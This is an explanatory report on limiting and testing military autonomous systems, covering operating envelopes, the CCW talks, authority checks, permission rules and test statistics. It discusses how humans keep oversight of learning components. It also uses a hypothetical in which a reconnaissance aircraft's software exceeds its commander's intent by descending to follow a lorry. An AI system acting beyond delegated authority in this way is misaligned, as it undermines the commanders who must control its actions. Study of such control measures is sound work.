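Some commanders will object that no army can test everything before a war, and that a system limited to tested conditions might go unused when the fighting moves somewhere new. This is a real drawback, and a commander may still decide to use the system outside those conditions. But the commander would then have no evidence of how likely it is to succeed, and should not treat this as equivalent to a risk with a known success rate.

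### What war adds

A car faces hazards such as weather and traffic, but a military system may also face an adversary who is trying to defeat it. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe a place of use by how predictable it is, how well users can observe it, how far they can control who and what enters it, and whether an adversary can interfere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced the study jointly.

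Boulanin and colleagues point out that an adversary can jam the radio link through which an operator supervises a weapon, so users need other limits that still work when supervision fails. Jamming can also undermine limits that looked safe. If an enemy blocks satellite navigation for 60 seconds while the reconnaissance aircraft flies in a wind of 5 m/s, the aircraft drifts at 0.5 m/s and ends up 30 metres off course. The wind and the obstacles are both within their limits, but the drift is twice the distance the aircraft keeps from obstacles.

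Deception is harder to write into an envelope. A limit on fog works because the limit does not affect the fog, but an enemy who learns which conditions a system handles badly will try to create them. This also affects the success rates discussed earlier. A unit might find that only 14% of its sorties take place in hard conditions, but an enemy who parks vehicles among tall obstacles and moves them on windy days can make most of the sorties that matter hard.

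The law also protects civilians and surrendering soldiers according to who they are and what they are doing, which sensors often cannot detect. A surrendering soldier may produce the same heat reading as one who is about to fire. Boulanin and colleagues therefore argue that a weapon's target profile (the heat, weight, speed or other technical features it searches for) cannot prevent unlawful attacks on its own.

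### Limits proposed for autonomous weapons

Boulanin and colleagues start from the fact that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it. The person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. They want users to have "reasonable certainty" about its effects, and propose several limits that would help:

- **Target type:** restrict the weapon to objects that are typically military, such as tanks, and make the target profile narrow.
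- **Duration:** limit how long the weapon operates on its own, because civilians may arrive and soldiers may surrender after someone activates it.
- **Area:** confine it to a place that the users understand.
- **Scale and effects:** know the type and number of munitions that it can deliver, and how widely they do damage.

Operating conditions can also include controls on the surroundings, such as closing an area of sea to civilian ships or putting up fences and warnings on land. Armed forces already use such measures around sea mines and automatic air defences. These controls are hard to apply in a town, and users must still judge whether a particular attack is lawful.

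People should also be able to supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. The reconnaissance aircraft with its single camera would need three people. If the testers used a crew of three, a unit with only two would be operating outside the tested conditions, so it would make sense to include crew size in the envelope.

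At a 2019 workshop held by SIPRI and the ICRC, experts tried out these measures on fictional land, sea and air scenarios. The exercise suggested that no single combination suits every case, and the study gives no maximum number of minutes or kilometres. Its limits depend on one another, so a weapon that operates for longer needs a smaller area or a narrower target profile, just as taller obstacles mean a lower wind limit for the aircraft. The Harpy, which searches for radars, has a fairly narrow target type, but its users would still need to know that no civilian radar in the area matches its criteria.

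Boulanin and colleagues think that for some weapons that attack objects, strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings may be enough without live supervision. But they think weapons that attack people are likely to need supervision or direct control in all circumstances, because whether a person is a lawful target can change from moment to moment.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed such limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts worked on possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

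One of its drafts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), came close to requiring an operational envelope. It would have required users to ensure they could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. States would have set the thresholds for these limits themselves. The draft would also have barred the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

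By the summer of 2026 the text no longer confined autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and military radars. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the Group to restore this restriction. An object can also become a lawful target because of how someone uses it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary service. A weapon with the bus on its target list could strike it after the soldiers had left. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

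The Group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 states had agreed on the basic elements. Austria's delegate was less satisfied, complaining at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared (UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

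At the 4 September session, recorded in another UN transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if people give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. An envelope that limits a weapon to tanks therefore makes it easier to control but does not take it outside the definition. At the same session, Turkey said it understood the text not to rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, people can control a weapon by setting limits in advance, though other states may want more.

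The member states met again in November to decide what to do with this work, and agreed to develop an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that states should choose their own forms of control. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while a campaigner called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

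Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifies how long one may operate or how large an area it may search. Until at least 2028, states will probably have to set those limits through their own policies, such as the US directive on autonomy in weapons.

### Conditions that nobody listed or can measure

Every operating envelope omits some conditions that a system may meet. Costello examined flight tests of an autonomous helicopter that had to find a landing site and land on it. In one test, somebody drove a golf cart into the site to see whether the helicopter would break off its approach. The system could complete the task under controlled conditions, but it failed in unanticipated conditions where a pilot would have used judgement.

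One response is to forbid every condition that the envelope does not list. Taken literally, this would ground the reconnaissance aircraft permanently, because every day there is something unlisted, such as a freshly ploughed field or an unusual pattern of shadows. The opposite rule, which allows everything that the envelope does not forbid, would permit flights in dangerous conditions that the analysts overlooked. Somebody therefore has to judge which differences from the listed conditions matter, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

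It helps to set a limit on the danger itself as well as on its known causes. The aircraft could keep a running estimate of how far it may have drifted since its last position correction, and climb away from obstacles when the estimate reaches 10 metres. In a wind of 5 m/s that would happen after 20 seconds. The rule works whether the cause is a tall building, enemy jamming or a broken aerial, so the analysts do not have to think of every cause in advance. But it would not help with a pole that is missing from the map, because the aircraft could hit the pole while exactly on course.

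Other conditions are well known but hard to measure. For example, the aircraft may have no sensor for ice on its wings. Its envelope could instead use temperature and humidity to rule out flights in cold, damp air. This would ground the aircraft on many days when no ice would have formed, which is reasonable if a crash would be serious. Sensors can also degrade during a mission, and Costello showed in simulations that they eventually no longer provide a good enough picture for sound decisions. The envelope should therefore include the state of the sensors as well as the weather.

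Civilians inside buildings are a harder case because a camera cannot see them, and substitutes such as the time of day or the number of parked cars are unreliable. Their presence may not matter much for a reconnaissance flight, but it could determine whether an attack by an armed system is lawful. A limit of "no civilians present" is of little use if neither the machine nor its crew can check it. If the commander cannot keep civilians out of the area either, the choice is between taking the mission off the list and requiring the machine to get a person's approval before it fires.

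## Limiting what a system may do without asking

A system can obey every limit on conditions and still do something its commander never delegated. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft is photographing a bridge in light wind, over open ground, inside its area and with plenty of battery. A lorry drives away from the bridge. The software has learned that pictures of vehicles are valuable, so it drops to 30 metres and follows the lorry over a farm. Nothing in the envelope forbids this, but the commander wanted pictures only of the bridge, and people on the ground can tell from the low pass that somebody is interested in the lorry.

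Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives a similar example in which a commander authorises a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles to cross a stretch of ocean, and they damage a protected reef on the way. Devitt also considers failures to act, asking whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded ship if doing so would reveal its position. Limits on depth or weather cannot settle that question.

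An authority limit restricts a system's actions directly, and it can differ for each function. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system may be autonomous in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. For example, a limit could allow an aircraft to steer itself but not to pick new targets.

### Gillespie's control hierarchy

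Gillespie's *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* has the most detailed design for authority limits. Gillespie calls such a limit "authorised power", the range of actions that one part of a system may take without referring to the part above it, with "no other actions being allowed".

This is a closed list. Closed lists are more practical for actions than for conditions because engineers choose which commands a machine can issue, but they can't control conditions such as the weather.

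Gillespie builds on 4D/RCS, an existing control architecture for uncrewed vehicles. Its designers modelled it on military command, and it extends from headquarters down to the motors of a single vehicle. It consists of nodes, each of which may be a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. A node takes orders from only one node above it. Sensor information can pass straight to the top, but orders must go down through every level, so an inquiry can later find out which node authorised an action.

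His version for human-machine teams has five levels. In a team with three reconnaissance aircraft, they might work like this:

| Level | Gillespie's name | In the aircraft team | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team leader | The person in charge | Anything the person's own orders allow |
| 2 | Human-machine interface | The control station | Choose which problems to display first |
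| 3 | Dynamic task manager | Software that shares out the work | Move a target from one aircraft to another |
| 4 | Individual task management | Software that runs one sortie | Change the route within the assigned area |
| 5 | Resources | An aircraft and its camera | Steer round a mast |

Every node goes through the same steps. Suppose the Level 4 software for one sortie has to get a photograph of the bridge.

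1. **Task.** The software receives the order "photograph the bridge within 10 minutes" and checks that the task itself is within its authority limit.
2. **Prediction.** It draws up several plans and uses its model of the surroundings to predict the result of each. Plan A cuts across a neighbouring area and takes 6 minutes. Plan B follows the river inside the assigned area and takes 9. Plan C also stays inside but takes 12.
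3. **Ranking.** It drops Plan C for being too slow and ranks A above B.
4. **Check.** It compares Plan A with its authority limit and rejects it, because the aircraft would leave its area.
5. **Next option.** It checks Plan B, which passes, and sends the necessary goals to Level 5.
6. **Fallback.** If smoke had closed the river route, no permitted plan would have remained. The aircraft would then have taken its fallback action, such as circling, and the software would have reported the problem to Level 3.

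Level 3 would go through the same steps with its own options. It might send another aircraft already on the far side of the smoke. If it had no permitted option either, it would refer the problem to the person in charge, who might allow the shortcut.

Ranking and checking are separate steps, so a high ranking does not help a plan pass the check. Plan A is three minutes faster than Plan B but fails the check, and it would still fail if it were eight minutes faster.

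The limits can change during a mission. Gillespie lets a higher level temporarily alter the limits of the level below if the higher level's own predictions support the change. The person in charge can also tighten a node's limits if its behaviour starts to look untrustworthy, so that more of its decisions need approval.

### Where a learning component may sit

Gillespie would allow machine learning in every part of a node except the part that makes the final check and issues orders, called the behaviour generator in 4D/RCS. A learning component could recognise obstacles, predict how long a route will take or propose a plan. Its plan would go through the same ranking and check as plans from ordinary software.

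Nobody can list in advance everything that a learning component might propose, so the check has to come between the component and any action. People can list what the check will let through, provided that it always gives the same output for the same input. Gillespie allows engineers to use AI techniques to develop tools for the check, but they must test the tools thoroughly and make sure that the tools cannot change after installation.

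Checking plans against the authority limit protects the commander against strange plans, but not against false information. The check compares a plan's predicted results with the limit, and the prediction may depend on a learning component's identification of an object. Devitt describes an image-recognition system that identifies an object as an enemy truck with 95% confidence, when it is a cardboard cut-out the enemy made to fool the system. If the authority limit lets the aircraft follow any truck it recognises with at least 90% confidence, the check will approve the chase.

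Some limits are much more reliable than others. A simple check can enforce "Do not release a weapon" whatever the cameras show, because this limit concerns only the machine's own commands. "Do not fly over people" is only as reliable as the software that detects people. Where possible, an authority limit should use facts that the machine can establish without interpreting images.

Gillespie sees a further difficulty at the higher levels, where the check is in effect a test of whether a plan's consequences are reasonable. "Reasonable" is a legal and social term with no exact engineering meaning. A limit for a motor or a route is fairly easy to write, but lawyers, social scientists and engineers would have to work together repeatedly to write one that represents proportionate harm to civilians. He does not think current machine learning could do this job in a way that would survive a legal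 challenge.

Gillespie applies the design on paper to a pilot releasing a weapon, a robot that cares for an elderly person and a planetary rover, but he reports no trial of authorised power. Other engineers have run 4D/RCS on ground vehicles crossing rough terrain, where learning mainly helped the vehicles to recognise obstacles. This is some evidence that the hierarchy can control a real machine that learns, but not that authority limits would hold in combat.

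### Permission rules that people can configure

A commander may want to delegate more on one mission than on another. COMPACT, a concept in a NATO paper, provides for this with configurable permission rules. Rules of that general kind for the reconnaissance aircraft might look like this:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Steer round an obstacle inside the area | Act and record it |
| Photograph an unplanned vehicle in passing | Act unless the operator objects within 10 seconds |
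| Follow a vehicle | Ask first |
| Leave the assigned area | Ask first |
| Descend below 50 metres near houses | Never |

On a mission to track lorries, the commander could change "follow a vehicle" from "ask first" to "act and record it" and leave the other rules unchanged. Under the original rules, the aircraft would have had to ask before following the lorry and could not have gone down to 30 metres over the farm at all.

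The rule in the second row should apply only when the control station has confirmed that it displayed the message. Otherwise, if the radio link fails, the operator cannot object, and the software may treat the silence as consent.

Changing a permission can also be dangerous. Patriot's automatic mode followed the rule "act unless stopped", and the officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 had not realised what the system would do in that mode. Before a control station accepts a change, it should probably show the operator which actions the system would immediately take as a result.

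Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, similarly divides permissions between a pilot and uncrewed aircraft. In his scenario, F-35 fighters and uncrewed Ghost Bats attack enemy air defences together. When a new threat appears, the Ghost Bats' software recommends a different formation. The mission commander in the F-35 lets the Ghost Bats make small manoeuvres on their own but keeps authority over lethal effects and the order of the attack. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it provides no evidence of whether a pilot under fire could keep track of these permissions.

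### Directives signed before the mission

Permission rules do not record why the commander thought the delegation was justified. Devitt proposes a document that would record this, called an "advance control directive". Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and operational experts. They would run the mission many times in simulation and change its speed to suit human thinking. A cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds would run slowly enough for people to examine each decision, while a months-long undersea patrol would run fast enough to hold their attention. The commander would then sign a document that covers, among other things:

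- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and crew it needs
- the missions and settings that the commander authorises
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- what the system must record for later review

During the mission, the system would compare what it senses with the situations in the directive and take only the actions the directive authorises. Devitt intends this for times when communications have failed, or when events move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. The less controversial uses on Devitt's list include torpedoes sent to disable a ship and robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

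Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that the patient and doctors discussed. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point has some force, but the second misses the main problem, since a commander should worry about a machine that sticks to an outdated plan.

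The medical comparison is more useful for deciding what makes a signature count. Courts give more weight to a directive when the patient was well informed and had discussed it at length with experts. By the same reasoning, a commander who received only part of the facts, or who ticked boxes on a form, has not really taken responsibility for what the system does. Devitt proposes that the commander who signs should know the system intimately, and that more senior officers should receive a summary of its main decision points.

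Nobody has yet shown that a directive of this kind works. Devitt proposes it, and cites existing war-gaming software that can corrupt sensor readings and delay messages as a sign that suitable simulations are possible. That software needed further development before anyone could validate it.

### Mission command for machines

Armed forces already delegate to people they cannot supervise. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves them to decide how. McCallum's *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance* (2019), an opinion piece in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication, argues that this could work for machines too. Senior officers can accept liability for actions they had no direct part in because they trust the system that recruited, trained and tested the people involved, and a machine would need something equivalent.

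McCallum suggests military aviation as a model. In aviation, engineers approve the aircraft and a separate organisation qualifies the crew. He finds a gap in this arrangement for machines that keep learning in service, because a change in their software is also a change in their training. He wants new authorities to approve the data that machines learn from, and regular tests to requalify machines as they learn or their surroundings change.

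The comparison with human subordinates has limits. Suppose a lieutenant sent to photograph the bridge finds that it has collapsed. The lieutenant knows the commander wanted to find out whether tanks could cross the river, so he or she looks for a ford. The aircraft photographs the rubble and flies home, unless its instructions cover what to do if the bridge is gone. Devitt therefore expects orders for machines to set out many more options than orders for people do.

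Such detailed orders have their own risks. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A sensible compromise is to let the machine choose how to pursue a goal, such as which routes and camera angles to use, but require it to ask a person before changing the goal.

### The cost of waiting for an answer

Referring a decision takes time, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. At 20 m/s, the reconnaissance aircraft travels 20 × 20 = 400 metres during a 20-second wait for an answer. If it asks permission to leave its area when it is 300 metres from the boundary, it will be 100 metres outside by the time the answer arrives.

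The aircraft therefore needs standing authority to hold safely while it waits. At a 30-degree bank, it flies a circle with a radius of about 71 metres in about 22 seconds, which is long enough to cover the wait. In a 5 m/s wind, it would drift about 110 metres downwind during that circle unless the autopilot corrected for it. The holding action needs its own limits, including enough clear space around it.

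Holding also takes up flight time. If the aircraft refers 30 decisions in a 45-minute flight and circles for 20 seconds each time, it spends 10 minutes waiting. It may also be a much easier target while it circles. Some systems have no safe way to wait. If a ship's gun holds its fire while a missile approaches, the effect is the same as deciding to let the missile through.

Answers take longer as the operator gets busier. Suppose one operator looks after four aircraft, and each refers a decision every two minutes on average, making one request every 30 seconds. If each request takes 20 seconds to settle, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time, and some requests arrive while the operator is still dealing with another. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds before the operator starts on a request. The average answer then takes 40 seconds,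 and the aircraft needs 800 metres instead of 400. With six aircraft, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

Gillespie suggests several ways to deal with operator overload. The control station could monitor the operator's response times and other signs of strain, and suggest ways to reduce the load. Somebody else could temporarily take over part of the chain of command, or a less important task could wait. The system should also rarely refer decisions that turn out not to need a person, because false alarms reduce trust.

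Letting the machines decide more for themselves is the quickest way to relieve an overloaded operator, but a unit is likely to be busiest when mistakes matter most. Gillespie therefore lets the task-sharing software suggest changes to the operator's workload but not make them. An operator with no time to think may still accept any suggestion that shortens the queue. It would be safer for the commander to decide before the mission which permissions may widen when an operator is overloaded, and which tasks to drop instead.

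Overload can also make an approval less meaningful. US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website). A NATO research group released a report in January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*). According to Nordic Defence Sector, the report found broad agreement that human control is necessary but differing views on what it means in practice. Twenty seconds is probably enough for an operator to exercise adequate judgement when approving a photograph, but it would be hard to defend for approving an attack while three other requests are waiting. Devitt adds that people who cannot keep up with a machine lose the sense that they are in charge, and may avoid intervening to escape blame.

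### When nobody can answer

If communications fail, the aircraft cannot refer decisions to a human. The cautious rule is to take the fallback action and return to base, but an enemy with a jammer could then end every sortie. Letting the aircraft decide everything itself once it loses contact is worse, because an enemy could then use a jammer to remove human control from an armed system whenever it chose.

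An advance directive is an intermediate option. The commander could authorise the aircraft to continue taking its planned photographs for up to 10 minutes after losing the link and then return, without following any vehicles. Losing the link would never give the aircraft authority that the commander had not signed for. The directive would still have to distinguish a lost link from a slow one, or the aircraft might return while an answer was on its way.

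Visser describes a strike in which the pilots of two F-35s must decide whether to continue after losing contact with headquarters on their way to attack a hardened building. They weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, and choose to continue by a different route. Before releasing their missiles, they check that the software's changes still fit the commander's intent and the limits set in the briefing. Mission command applies to the pilots, who have the authority to abort. The missiles have very little discretion and adjust only their own approach and aim point. An uncrewed aircraft on the same mission would have nobody on board to make the final judgement, so its commander would have to make it earlier and with less information.

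### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A check on each action can miss a harm that no single action causes. Suppose three aircraft are watching a river crossing, and each may leave to recharge when its battery falls below 30%. Since they took off together, they all leave together, and the crossing goes unwatched for the next 20 minutes. No one authorised that gap, even though every aircraft stayed within its authority limit.

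The hierarchy partly addresses this problem. Nodes at the same level share information and compare their revised plans, and the task manager above them can see all the tasks. If the manager's own limit requires at least two aircraft to stay, it can delay the second departure, but only if its information is up to date. Gillespie warns that letting lower nodes trade tasks among themselves reduces the manager's workload but may leave it with out-of-date information.

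A single machine can also cause harm gradually, through a series of small permitted actions. The aircraft might be allowed to move its route by up to 100 metres to avoid an obstacle. If the software measures each change from the latest route, ten 100-metre changes in the same direction will take the aircraft a kilometre from where the commander expected it. Measuring every change from the original route prevents this.

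A limit can depend on how many times something happens, as with Gillespie's care robot. An elderly person has a legal right to refuse medicine, so the robot may do no more than offer it again after five minutes. Each refusal is acceptable by itself, but several in a row may not be, so they trigger an alert for a medical professional to judge what is happening.

Running totals only limit harms that someone has thought to count, and they usually reset with each mission. A dozen permitted flights over the same farm in a week could show an enemy where the army plans to attack. The software that runs one flight has no record of the other eleven, and even that record would not show what the enemy could infer from them. An officer who sees the whole week's flights would have to notice the pattern and change the next day's orders.

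## Testing whether the limits are right

The limits on the reconnaissance aircraft are estimates until somebody tests them. A limit may be so loose that the aircraft crashes while flying within it, or so tight that it rules out flights the aircraft could make safely.

### Dependability cases

Test results go into a dependability case, which connects a claim to its evidence through an argument. Tate and colleagues trace this approach to safety engineering. Engineers used to rely on showing that a developer had followed a good process. As software in aviation and medicine grew more complex, this no longer seemed adequate, and they began to ask for evidence about the product as well.

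One claim for the aircraft might be that in winds up to 10 m/s, among obstacles no taller than 5 metres, it collides with something on fewer than 1% of sorties. Three smaller claims could support this:

- The map shows every obstacle.
- The software plans every route at least 15 metres from mapped obstacles.
- The aircraft drifts no more than 10 metres from its route.

Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and the argument has to show that the smaller claims together are enough to support the main one. In this case they are not, because a crane could be on the map and still swing its arm across the route. An examiner can find that gap by reading the argument before any flight takes place.

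The evidence can come from several places, each with a different weakness:

| Evidence | What it could show about the aircraft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design proof | The software never plans a route within 15 metres of a mapped obstacle | Depends on assumptions, such as a correct map |
| Simulation | How drift varies over thousands of imagined sorties | May leave out whatever causes a real crash |
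| Field trials | How often the real aircraft collides in the conditions flown | Too few sorties to reveal rare failures |
| Operating history | How the aircraft behaves with ordinary crews | Past missions may have been easier than the next one |

A design proof uses mathematics to check every state that a model of the software can reach, while a test checks only some of them. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues note that the conditions a proof assumes correspond naturally to the limits on environment and mission in a licence. A proof cannot show that those conditions hold. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu showed four senior naval officers a procedure for choosing helicopter landing sites, based on a specification that the two researchers had checked with a theorem prover. All four officers accepted it as a model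 of how a qualified pilot behaves, provided that its assumptions were valid. If a sensor wrongly registers a slope as level ground, the helicopter can tip over even though the software followed the procedure correctly.

Combining the evidence is harder than listing it. Tate and colleagues found in 2016 that even safety research, the most advanced part of the field, offered few practical methods for combining cases about separate modules into a case about the whole system.

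### Judging behaviour without a model answer

Testers need a way to tell good behaviour from bad. This is easy for a calculator, because they know the right answer to each sum, but nobody knows the ideal route through a particular group of trees in a particular wind. Tate and colleagues propose a "normative oracle", a procedure for scoring behaviour against a standard set in advance. They compare its three parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. For the reconnaissance aircraft, these might be:

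- **Standard:** stay at least 5 metres from every obstacle, remain inside the assigned area, and bring back a photograph in which the lorry's markings are readable.
- **Grader:** software that compares the flight path with a survey of the site, and an analyst who examines the photograph.
- **Score:** pass or fail for distance and area, and a mark out of ten for the photograph.

The oracle checks the result, so the best route need not be known. Tate and colleagues give the example of rough terrain, where choosing a good path may be difficult but getting stuck is obviously bad. An oracle can also test a small part of the machine, for instance by checking that airspeed stays within 3% of its target.

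Testers should track the aircraft's flight path from the ground, because an aircraft that has drifted 20 metres without detecting it will record a perfect flight. They should also keep the scores separate, because averaging them could let excellent photographs make up for flying too close to a pole.

A score gives more information than a pass. An aircraft that flies 6 metres from a pole has met the standard, but if its planned distance was 15 metres, it has drifted 9 metres, close to the 10 metres its envelope allows. Engineers then have a reason to investigate before there is a crash.

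Developers sometimes build an oracle's check into the machine as a run-time monitor, which then needs its own oracle. Tate and colleagues report that developers on the Boeing 787 turned a check for misaligned transponder data into a routine for handling such data, but set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing. As a result, the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

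### How many sorties a claim needs

If the aircraft has the same probability *p* of colliding on every sortie, and no sortie affects another, the chance of flying *n* sorties without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To show that *p* is below 1%, testers choose enough sorties that an aircraft with a collision probability of exactly 1% would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through them all. The number they need is

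n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 sorties without a collision. Statisticians say that such a result shows the claim at 95% confidence. An aircraft that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many bad aircraft developers submit for testing.

The earlier table of staged permissions had four combinations of wind and terrain. Testing each one separately takes 4 × 299 = 1,196 sorties, or about four months of flying at ten sorties a day. Splitting 299 sorties across all four combinations would leave about 75 for each, and 75 sorties without a collision only rule out collision rates above about 4%. The revised envelope excludes strong wind among tall obstacles, which saves 299 sorties.

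The test is also hard on good aircraft:

| True collision probability | Chance of passing one test of 299 sorties | Chance of passing all four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

An aircraft with a true collision rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the claim allows, would still fail any given test about a quarter of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing one collision and increasing the number of sorties to 473 for each combination. The aircraft would then pass about 92% of the time.

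They have to choose this rule before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 sorties, have one collision, and then decide to fly another 174 and apply the rule that allows one collision. An aircraft with a true collision rate of 1% would have about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

Testing for rarer failures takes far more flying. To show that collisions happen on fewer than one sortie in 10,000, testers would have to fly about 30,000 sorties without a collision in each combination of conditions. A commander might reasonably want at least that much evidence that an armed system will not attack the wrong people, but nobody is likely to run that many trials.

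Engineers need fewer test flights when they understand what causes a failure. The aircraft's drift grows with both wind speed and obstacle height. If it stays within 10 metres at the worst permitted points (a wind of 10 m/s with 5-metre obstacles, and 5 m/s with 10-metre obstacles), engineers have good reason to expect less drift everywhere else in the envelope. They also learn more from each flight by measuring the drift than by recording only whether the aircraft crashed.

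This reasoning does not work for software whose decisions nobody can explain. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, an IDA roadmap for testing (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), argues that testers of such software cannot draw conclusions about situations they have not tried. A program that recognises poles in bright sun and in heavy cloud could still miss them at dusk.

### Trials that prove less than they seem to

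The calculation assumes that the test sorties resemble the missions the aircraft will fly. A developer who chooses the trials can easily break this assumption without meaning to. Suppose the aircraft collides on 5% of gusty sorties and never on calm ones, and a fifth of real missions are gusty. Its overall collision rate is 1%. If the developer's engineers avoid gusts to protect an expensive prototype, it will always complete the 299 sorties without a collision.

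A developer can also keep testing new versions of the software until one passes. If ten versions each have a true collision rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Anyone who sees only the successful test will be much too confident in that version. An independent body should therefore choose the trials, and the dependability case should include every failed attempt.

Repeated trials in identical conditions show some of a system's variability but not how it performs in other conditions, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). For example, 299 sorties along one route past the same poles in the same week may reveal little more than the first few did.

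The calculation also becomes less reliable if an enemy tries to create conditions that the system handles badly. A failure rate measured in trials without an adversary may therefore not hold in war, however many sorties the testers flew.

Testers can have a team play the enemy, but the team's failure to find a trick does not prove that none exists. Porter and colleagues suggest instead estimating how quickly an adversary can find a new way to exploit the system and how quickly the system's own side can respond. Suppose an enemy finds a new trick four weeks after each repair, and each repair takes two weeks. The system is then free of known tricks for about two-thirds of the time. But at ten sorties a day, repeating one test of 299 sorties takes a month, so a side that fully retests every repair would fall behind. It would need to know which earlier test evidence still applies after an update.

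### What simulation can add

Testers can use a simulator to try flights that would be too dangerous, expensive or numerous to make in the air, and to concentrate on rare events. Suppose a violent gust hits one sortie in 1,000 and causes a collision in 2% of those sorties. An ordinary simulation would produce about one such collision in 50,000 runs. Testers could instead put the gust into half of 10,000 runs, see about 100 collisions, and count each as 1/500 of a collision to correct for the extra gusts. The estimate is still one in 50,000, but it is based on about 100 collisions instead of one and takes a fifth as many runs. Tate and colleagues list this technique, called importance sampling, among the ways to estimate the probability of rare failures.

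The answer is only as accurate as the model of the gust and the aircraft. The drift calculation for the reconnaissance aircraft assumes that the error in its speed estimate is a tenth of the wind speed. If the real error is a fifth, the aircraft will drift 20 metres at the edge of its envelope instead of 10, and could hit an obstacle it planned to pass at 15 metres. A few well-measured real flights would probably reveal the mistake, but even a million simulated sorties using the same assumption would not.

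The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to use simulation alongside live tests, not instead of them. It wants them to use government-owned simulators, run the machine's actual software in them where practical, and compare the results with physical tests. The comparison should cover how much the results vary as well as their average. For example, suppose the simulator and the real aircraft both drift 8 metres on average, and both drifts follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 metre in the simulator and 4 metres in the real aircraft, the simulated drift will almost never reach 15 metres, but the real drift will exceed it about 4% of the time.

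Some autonomous software does not behave realistically when run faster than real time. At real-time speed, simulating 30,000 sorties of 45 minutes each would take one computer more than two and a half years, but 100 computers could finish in about nine days.

The Department of Defense also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. For instance, testers might decide that their simulations are worth as much as 150 real sorties without a collision, and so fly only about 150 more, which could save months. But they cannot use the statistics to check whether the simulations are worth that many sorties, so they have to justify the number in the dependability case.

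For tasks too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly, Porter and colleagues suggest treating the system like a junior doctor. It first does its least risky job under supervision, while recording what it would have done with more authority. The reconnaissance aircraft could fly over open ground while planning routes through a nearby village, and testers could score the plans. The testers would learn about its decisions, but not about how far it would drift when flying between the buildings.

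### A helicopter that chose its own landing sites

The most detailed public example of such testing may be *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, a study by Costello, Jewell and Xu from the University of Maryland and Aurora Flight Sciences. Aurora had built a system for the US Office of Naval Research that could fly a UH-1 helicopter to troops who needed supplies. The study examined one part of the job, choosing a landing site on unprepared ground and landing there. A qualified pilot was on board for all 21 flights, ready to take over.

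The flights took place between December 2017 and May 2018. Costello and colleagues later divided them into two groups, like the stages of a military test programme:

| | Scripted flights | Field flights |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
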